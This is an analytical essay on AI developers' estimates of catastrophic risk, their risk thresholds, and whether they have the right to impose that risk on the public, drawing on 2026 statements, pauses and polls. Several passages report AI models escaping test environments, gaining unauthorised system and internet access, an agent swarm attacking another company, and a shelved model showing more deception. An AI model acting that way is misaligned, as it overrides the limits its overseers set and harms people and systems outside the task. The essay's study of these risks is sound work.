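# AI developers' appetite for catastrophic risk and their right to accept it for everyone

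## What it means to accept a catastrophic risk for other people

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world. Several leaders and researchers at these frontier developers put the chance that the technology ends in catastrophe for humanity at 10 percent or more, and they continue to build it. Roughly, they fear that AI systems will become far better than people at everything that confers power while pursuing goals not aligned with human ones, or that people will use such systems to make weapons of mass destruction. Their decision to continue raises two questions that need separate answers: whether the risk is worth taking, and whether the people taking it have any right to do so for the rest of the world.

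In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts with a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks the passenger whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would say no.

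He then compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. The odds of the jump are part of the story, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The stakes in the AI case are larger on both sides: GPT-5 might do vastly more good than five saved minutes, and an AI that slipped out of control could kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver at least asks. Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives the release might endanger. (OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but then even a 10 percent risk comes to nothing nine times in ten.)

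Häggström holds that all these differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. That seems right for the missing permission. But a larger benefit is, by itself, a reason to accept more risk, so his conclusion about the stakes also requires judging that the possible harm exceeds the hoped-for good by many orders of magnitude. Not knowing the odds doesn't show that they are worse than 1 percent, but it does raise the question of who bears the burden of proof. Häggström places it on developers, who should show before release that the risk is small.

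Decision theorists call a choice with known probabilities a decision "under risk", and a choice whose probabilities are unknown or only partly known a decision "under uncertainty". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and treating the odds as known is a simplification. This simplification is harmless for a machine part with a long record of failures, but much less reliable for an expert's guess about a new kind of part. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are also guesses, about an event with no record at all.

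### The parts of the decision

Risk acceptance means going ahead while acknowledging that things could go badly wrong, so a developer who thinks catastrophe is impossible has not accepted the risk of it. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, ties the idea to the question "How safe is safe enough?" When the harm would fall on other people, going ahead is also risk imposition, because it exposes them to a possible harm, whether or not that harm ever happens. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the fat in a person's diet, which is largely that person's choice, with a liquefied natural gas plant, whose neighbours mostly had no say. Advanced AI resembles the gas plant, but it exposes everyone alive to the risk.

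A decision to accept a catastrophic risk for other people has four parts. The risk estimate is the probability that a person assigns to catastrophe; for AI, people often call it p(doom). The expected benefit is the good the person thinks the project could do, weighted by its likelihood. The risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the person would still go ahead. These three are the person's own judgments, but the fourth part, the authority to decide, depends on the person's relationship to everyone else.

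A risk threshold makes sense only in relation to a benefit. In *Should GPT exist?*, a 2023 post written while he was working at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for a person's own threshold. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström's retelling keeps the 2 percent but replaces the benefit with continued AI development and the hope that AI will rescue humanity from its other dangers. A person could reasonably accept a 2 percent risk for one of these benefits but not for the other.

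Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that deciding whether a risk is acceptable always means choosing between options, so no single all-purpose number can express what a society will accept. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued against the idea that some risks are too small to need weighing. He held that nobody should judge a risk without considering the benefits of the technology that brings it and the views of everyone it may expose. A world without advanced AI would have its own chance of disaster, and a person who thinks that chance is high has a reason to tolerate more risk from AI.

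Two people can therefore have different thresholds even if they have the same risk appetite, because they may expect different benefits or fear different alternatives. Risk appetite is how readily a person trades a chance of catastrophe for a chance of benefit. Somebody who never goes skydiving may have little appetite for risk, but they may also believe that parachutes often fail, or not expect to enjoy it. Psychologists can measure risk appetite separately from perceived risk and expected benefit. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) presents a questionnaire covering five areas of life, including money and health, in which people separately rate how likely they are to do a risky thing, how risky they think it is, and how much benefit they expect from it.

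If three people weighing the same AI project expect the same benefit from it and see the same alternatives to it, any difference between their thresholds comes from their appetite for risk.

| Person | Risk estimate | Risk threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10% | 15% | Proceed |
| Cautious citizen | 10% | 1% | Refuse |
| Pessimistic citizen | 30% | 15% | Refuse |

The developer and the cautious citizen interpret the evidence the same way but differ in their appetite for risk, meaning how much danger they would accept for the potential benefits. The pessimistic citizen has the same appetite as the developer but refuses because they believe the risk is higher. Good evidence that the true risk is 10 percent would turn the pessimist into a supporter but would not change the cautious citizen's mind.

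Much stronger evidence could still resolve the disagreement between the developer and the cautious citizen. Both would proceed if safety research lowered their estimates of the risk to half a percent, and both would refuse at 20 percent. Their different appetites for risk lead them to different decisions only when the estimate is between 1 and 15 percent, a range that includes many of the estimates people in the industry give.

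Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Fischhoff and colleagues found that debates about risk become much clearer when participants try to separate questions of fact from questions of value, but that a clean separation is often impossible because values shape which facts people look for and how they read them. A developer who badly wants to build may estimate a 10 percent chance of catastrophe where a neutral observer with the same evidence estimates 20. The gap looks like a difference of belief, but the developer's appetite for risk may have produced it.

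### What "10 percent" can refer to

The comparison in the table is also valid only if all three people mean the same event, and in the public argument about AI, people often mean different ones.

People who discuss catastrophic risk from AI may have different outcomes in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) groups several outcomes under existential catastrophe. Extinction means no living humans remain. Irreversible collapse means civilisation permanently loses the capacity it needs, though some people survive. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses its influence over its own future and any means of regaining it, which could happen gradually and without a disaster. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers all of these. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" for extinction alone in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*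 (2026).

Whether disempowerment belongs on the list is debatable. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but concedes that someone optimistic about the future such AI systems would create could reject this premise. Here "existential catastrophe" means human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future that is comparably bad, so an optimist could argue that disempowerment does not qualify because it would not be as bad as extinction.

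Some estimates of AI risk seem to disagree only because they describe different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recounts. Amodei is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger, because things could go really badly and still leave billions of people alive.

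Estimates of the risk also cover different periods. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, makes vague predictions testable by defining the event, setting a date and waiting. Harford notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory test when the event would kill everyone. A forecasting project that Tetlock belongs to puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050, so the upper bound is ten times as high with twenty more years. Over longer periods, the time limit may hardly matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports researchers' estimates of the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2 percent with no time limit and 14.4 percent with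 a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5 percent both times, so it seems that most of the researchers were already thinking of this century when they were given no limit.

An estimate of catastrophic risk can cover one model or everything the field will ever build. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger called current risks low. His 10 percent concerns systems that do not yet exist. The distinction matters because risks add up. Häggström points out that anyone who accepts a 2 percent risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and for each rival's next model, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If every release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving $n$ releases is $0.98^n$, which drops below one half at the thirty-fifth. To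 keep the total risk for all thirty-five at 2 percent, each could carry only about 0.06 percent, so a threshold meant for the whole enterprise is far too high for a single product.

Less obviously, a number may or may not carry an "if". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its figure from a chain of steps:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\,1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\,\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that transformative AI arrives at all, and $p_2$ is the probability that it takes over if it does. The bracket is the probability that a takeover ends in doom, which it does unless the AI is both well aligned with human interests and corrigible, meaning that people can correct it. Within the bracket, $p_3$ is the probability that the AI is badly aligned, and $p_4$ is the probability that a well-aligned AI is not corrigible. All four depend on the time horizon. Someone who sees an even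 chance that such AI arrives by the deadline, and a 20 percent chance of doom if it does, will report a p(doom) of 10 percent. For a company deciding whether to build such AI, the relevant figure is nearer 20 percent. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made this kind of conditional forecast. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Conditions also get added when people repeat an estimate. Maxwell's article attaches "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's 10 percent, but the sentence Harford quotes from Hubinger doesn't include that condition.

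Harford suspects that swapping such numbers is a poor way to begin a serious conversation. His complaint is fair as far as precision goes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who finds 10 percent "not unreasonable", says that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. But a developer who goes ahead without naming a figure still acts as though the risk were low enough to be worth taking.

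### A good bet and the right to take it

Suppose the developer in the table is right that the risk is 10 percent, the benefits are enormous, and 15 percent is a wise limit on acceptable risk. The cautious citizen still objects, and those assumptions don't justify imposing the developer's limit on the citizen. Similarly, a fund manager has no right to bet a client's savings without asking, even if the bet is a good one.

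The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 exchange at Cato Unbound about whether economists should have more votes than other people, he granted that they might know best and replied: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argued that if being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule if Catholicism were true, and Catholics with enough power could settle that question for themselves. In his view, expertise supports authority only where a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. Frontier AI developers would struggle to meet that test, because well-informed people disagree about how large the danger is, and how much danger to accept is not a technical question.

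The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out Joseph Raz's theory, which separates knowledge from authority less firmly. On this theory, one person normally has authority over another if the second person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgement. A developer might try to claim this kind of authority, but it would have to meet a standard set by each citizen's own reasons. A better estimate of the danger does not show that a cautious citizen has reason to accept that danger.

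Legitimacy here means having the right to make a decision that affects others. Most theories of it concern states, which give orders and enforce them. An AI company does neither, but it exposes people to a danger, and the question is whether it has the right to do that. One distinction from the theory of the state still applies. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if the order it imposes secures its citizens' freedom and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, and a state can be either without the other. Similarly, people can have the right to take a gamble that isn't worth taking. If all the passengers in the taxi understand the odds and tell the driver to jump, the decision is theirs and he has their permission, but it is still a terrible trade for five minutes. A well-informed public could also vote for an AI programme that is too dangerous to be worth it.

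A good outcome does not settle either question. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them examined the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but Häggström recounts that their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then, and the billions who shared the risk had no say.

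When people ask what gave OpenAI or Google the right to release its models, Aaronson asks in return what gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, the car or the internet. The comparison is partly persuasive, since societies usually let inventors disrupt other people's lives without a vote. It is less persuasive when a developer believes the invention might kill everyone, because few printers can have believed that about the press. Aaronson also asks by what right anyone would now take the technology away, which is harder to dismiss. A ban would deny people whatever cures or wealth AI might have brought them, including people who would gladly have accepted the risk. A government that stops the developers is therefore also choosing for others, and needs the authority to do so.

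## What AI developers say the risk is, and why they continue

Much of the public evidence that developers believe AI could cause a catastrophe comes from a few days in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning and colleagues agreed with him.

### The resignation and the replies

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that models had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In the worst incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

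On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, and a self-improving kind would build its own successors. Coxon said that the people making AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He gave no percentage, so "could" might mean quite a small chance.

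Coxon also questioned the companies' authority to take this risk, calling the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from "a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. In Axios' *Scoop*, he says he never saw Anthropic compromise safety to outlast a competitor, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger answered within a day. He leads alignment science at Anthropic, which works on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes his next sentence, which said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet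 have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, gave the fullest account. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. According to Marks, researchers can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. "Insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

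None of these people spoke for Anthropic. Marks said he was writing in a personal capacity. Hubinger wrote "we" when stating the belief but "I personally" when giving the number, and The Next Web treats the number as his own estimate, not a company forecast. The company said little. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a statement to CBS about the strength of Anthropic's safeguards.

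The closest thing to a reply from a company leader came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Amodei, too, was writing in a personal capacity. But the essay commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, a promise only someone running the company can make. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down.

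Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports. They disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public anger about data centres had been growing for months. He also points out that this kind of chain reaction can amplify true and false warnings equally well. The number of views is therefore not evidence of whether Coxon was right. Replies from people still at the company are better evidence, at least of what they believe.

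### Why they continue

Coxon gives different reasons why the two companies continue. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. Marks also mentions the race against less responsible developers, and adds commercial incentives, which are considerable. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

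Amodei continues partly because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. If he is right about the medicine, that is a serious reason to tolerate some risk, though it doesn't establish how much.

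In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", and writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Anthropic's strategy is therefore to build carefully, succeed commercially, and make competitors copy its precautions. He says this "race to the top" works best when the careful company is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

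Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei barely argues for his claim that good management can make AI safe enough. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify the strategy. If even the best company's precautions are badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them through a race isn't worth hurrying everyone towards superintelligence.

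Hubinger's admission makes the objection harder to dismiss. Amodei may be right that the right choices would make the risk very small, but Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, said in September that he did not yet know what those choices were for superintelligence. Both could be correct, but then the argument for continuing depends on working out those choices in time.

According to Nolan, both companies expect more powerful models to work out how to build safer successors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out this idea in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. It gives the companies a safety reason to keep improving their models. But the plan needs a model capable enough to do the research and trustworthy enough for people to rely on the results. If the capability arrives first, the plan adds to the danger it was meant to reduce. Pachocki himself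 called racing towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company.

Marks says he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. That is a good reason to work there if the company will build AI with or without him, but it doesn't mean the company should build it.

### The leaders' numbers

Few serving leaders have attached a number to the danger, and those who have were not all estimating the same thing.

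| Person | Position | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | By September 2025 | Up to 20% | "p(doom)", not defined further | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
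| Geoffrey Hinton | No longer builds AI; left Google in 2023 | By September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |

Amodei gave his 25 percent figure at an event in Washington. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that the interviewer asked for his p(doom), and he said he hated the term before answering. He put the chance that things go "really, really well" at 75 percent. The two figures add up to 100, leaving no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably describing two broad directions rather than estimating the chance of extinction. A later article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), gives his range as 10 to 25 percent for a "catastrophic outcome".

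Musk's number is less well documented, since Axios does not report where or when he gave it. Hubinger's estimate is the only one in the table with a deadline, so only his can be converted into an annual rate. Spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year.

Other leaders have described the danger without giving a figure. Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at the company, called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "not zero". Almost anyone who thinks the event is possible could say that, and the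 lack of a number does not imply a low estimate.

The table shows that some of the people building frontier AI think there is a substantial chance of disaster, and that they had said so before Coxon resigned. It doesn't show who is most pessimistic or what the risk is.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach people who have never made a public statement. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The question that set no time limit on the risk drew 1,321 answers. Half were 5 percent or less, but a minority of much higher answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Amodei's 25 percent is well above the typical answer, though many respondents must have given similar figures for the mean to be that high.

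The estimates depend on how the question is worded. Nolan notes that in the group's 2022 survey, the typical respondent said 5 percent when asked about AI advances in general and 10 percent when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in catastrophe. Perhaps naming a specific path made the outcome easier to imagine. Nolan describes the 10 percent as close to Hubinger's figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because the respondents had no deadline and could count disempowerment, whereas Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years.

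Respondents answered these surveys before the AI agents of 2026 existed and before any of the incidents that changed Amodei's mind about pacing.

They also do not describe the staff of frontier developers. Someone who publishes a machine learning paper may be a doctoral student working on medical images, or an engineer at a firm that has never trained a frontier model. Many who do train such models may publish nothing. Marks's remark about senior employees concerns the right group, but it is one man's impression.

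The staff are not a neutral sample either. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, explains that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. When a company attracts people who are already worried, agreement among three employees that the danger is real is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be, even though the employees know the technology far better than most strangers do.

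### Those who see little or no risk

Axios reports that Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, says any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". According to The Next Web, some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading for the leap in ability that the warnings depend on.

The computer scientist Cal Newport describes the systems behind the summer's attacks as ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that such systems can become superintelligent on their own. But he thinks that agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time will inevitably cause harm, and that the companies should stop building agents of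 that kind.

Developers who share these views believe they are accepting little or no risk, but if they are mistaken, they still impose a risk on everyone else. Critics could then fault them for missing a danger, or for not looking hard enough for it, and the question of how much danger is tolerable would hardly come up. The charge against Amodei or Hubinger is different, because they say the danger exists.

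### Whether anyone has said when they would stop

None of the figures in the table is a risk threshold. Amodei's 25 percent was his estimate of the risk, and it doesn't show the highest risk at which he would continue.

Amodei's decision to continue does not imply that his threshold is at least 25 percent. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if the company continues, and at 26 percent if it stops and leaves the field to less careful rivals. That person could continue with no appetite for risk, because stopping looks slightly more dangerous. Continuing would imply a threshold of at least 25 percent only if stopping removed the danger. Amodei's phrase "very small" further complicates any inference about his threshold, because it describes the risk if people make the right choices, while his 25 percent presumably allowed for the wrong ones.

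Amodei came nearest to naming a stopping point in November 2026. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition includes no number, and it concerns whether safe development is possible, not whether it is likely. Somebody who believed that safe development is possible but that this attempt will probably fail could still go on under it.

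Anthropic used to have something closer to a rule, but in February 2026 it dropped a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the power of its models to the strength of its safeguards, according to The Next Web. Scott Aaronson gave a number, 2 percent, but it was a personal figure that bound nobody.

Musk has described his attitude to the risk, but not how much of it he would accept. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he thought AI would most likely turn out well. Axios reports that he had also "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This was a remark rather than a policy, but if he meant it, he took some consolation in being able to watch a disaster that would happen to everyone.

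### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers sometimes pause their work. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

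During that second pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

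So OpenAI has limits on what it will tolerate from a particular model or containment system, and it gave up a product launch because of at least one of them. A company can enforce such limits strictly and still have no view about how likely AI development as a whole is to end in catastrophe, or what likelihood would be too high. OpenAI resumed training once it had dealt with the internet access, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Nolan, on 28 August, ten days after announcing its first pause, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

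Anthropic's restraint is easier to measure because the company has given specific durations. In November it promised, as an experiment, not to use any model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training. It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of such measures using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland works with. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the second estimate is slightly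 too low.

Lifland considers the 14-day rule worth having, partly as practice for longer waits. Häggström (2026) is scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. In his view the only safe option is to stop the car, and he now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate figure for Amodei's proposal.

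### Whether the warnings are marketing

All of this assumes that developers mean what they say. If they don't, they have not accepted a catastrophic risk and are frightening the public for money.

There are grounds for suspicion about the developers' warnings, because saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares, and Axios found that many people took it for either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Ramkumar told PBS News Hour that David Sacks, an adviser to the US president on AI, accuses companies like Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that they use fear to shape rules in their own favour. Newport had already called the leaders' warnings misleading in June, in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026).

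Coxon's announcement was planned. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, timing that paddo attributes to an ordinary press embargo. Anyone with a message wants people to hear it, and planning doesn't show that the message is false or that Anthropic was involved.

Coxon's finances count against the marketing theory. He quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI shares, so he could profit if fear raises the value of AI companies. But he also said a ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and an investor in OpenAI would have little financial reason to want one.

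What the researchers wrote is also poor advertising. A company might attract investors by saying its product is dangerously powerful, but probably not by saying it has no plan for controlling it, particularly if it must set out its risks in a prospectus before it can list its shares. A marketing campaign would also tend to exaggerate what people believe in private, whereas Coxon says he saw executives play down their private beliefs in public. That is only his word, but Marks's remark about senior staff suggests the same.

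Some of the evidence that developers' warnings are sincere comes from outside the companies or from before they had anything to sell. Hinton continued his warnings after leaving Google. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Even Newport no longer attributes the companies' behavior to commercial interests. In September he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could abandon their most dangerous kind of agent with essentially no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that they persist out of a sincere, almost religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

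People can believe a claim that they also profit from making. Commercial interest may well influence which dangers a company discusses and when, but it does much less to explain why the head of alignment science at a company about to go public would volunteer that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

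## How much AI risk the public will accept

Frontier developers have not said what chance of catastrophe would make them stop, and no known survey has asked the public what that number should be. Pollsters have asked people, mostly Americans, how much AI worries them, how fast they want it to develop and whether they trust the companies building it. Most of the answers are cautious, but the polls seldom show whether people are unwilling to accept much risk, think the risk is high, expect little benefit or distrust the companies.

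### Polls taken after the September warnings

The polling company Public First began questioning 2,064 US adults online for POLITICO five days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 percent answered "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The word "could" makes the top answer hard to interpret, because a person can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still think it probably won't.

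Public First also asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Forty-eight percent said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. At least 15 percent of the sample must therefore have seen a moderate or greater risk without choosing a pause. They may have thought the risk worth taking, or they may have been undecided, since 21 percent of the sample chose neither option.

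In a CBS News poll published on 18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. NORC recruits its panel at random, which makes the sample more reliable than one of volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About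 half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

Quinnipiac University released the most detailed of these polls, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. Asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent of people said they were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

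Quinnipiac then gave people four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down, so at most 23 percent chose either of the two faster options. Public First's poll didn't offer slowing down as an option, and many of the 48 percent who chose a pause would probably have taken it. The options a poll offers can therefore make the public look more or less opposed to AI development.

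The September warnings may have changed public opinion less than the coverage suggested. In a Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March.

### What a worried answer can mean

The 38 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who are very concerned about human survival could include both people who think extinction is likely and people who think it is very unlikely but too terrible to ignore.

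The 86 percent figure also shows only that most people think some safety is worth some delay. The only drawback Quinnipiac attached to the standards was slower development. Someone willing to accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for the benefits of AI would still prefer a 5 percent chance, and might happily wait a year or two for the reduction. To learn whether people find the risk unacceptable, a pollster would have to ask about giving up the benefits rather than postponing them.

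Answers about pace have a similar problem. The cautious citizen and the pessimistic citizen described earlier would both tell Quinnipiac to stop, though the pessimist's threshold is fifteen times as high. Other people may hardly think about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could want AI to slow down without having any view about extinction.

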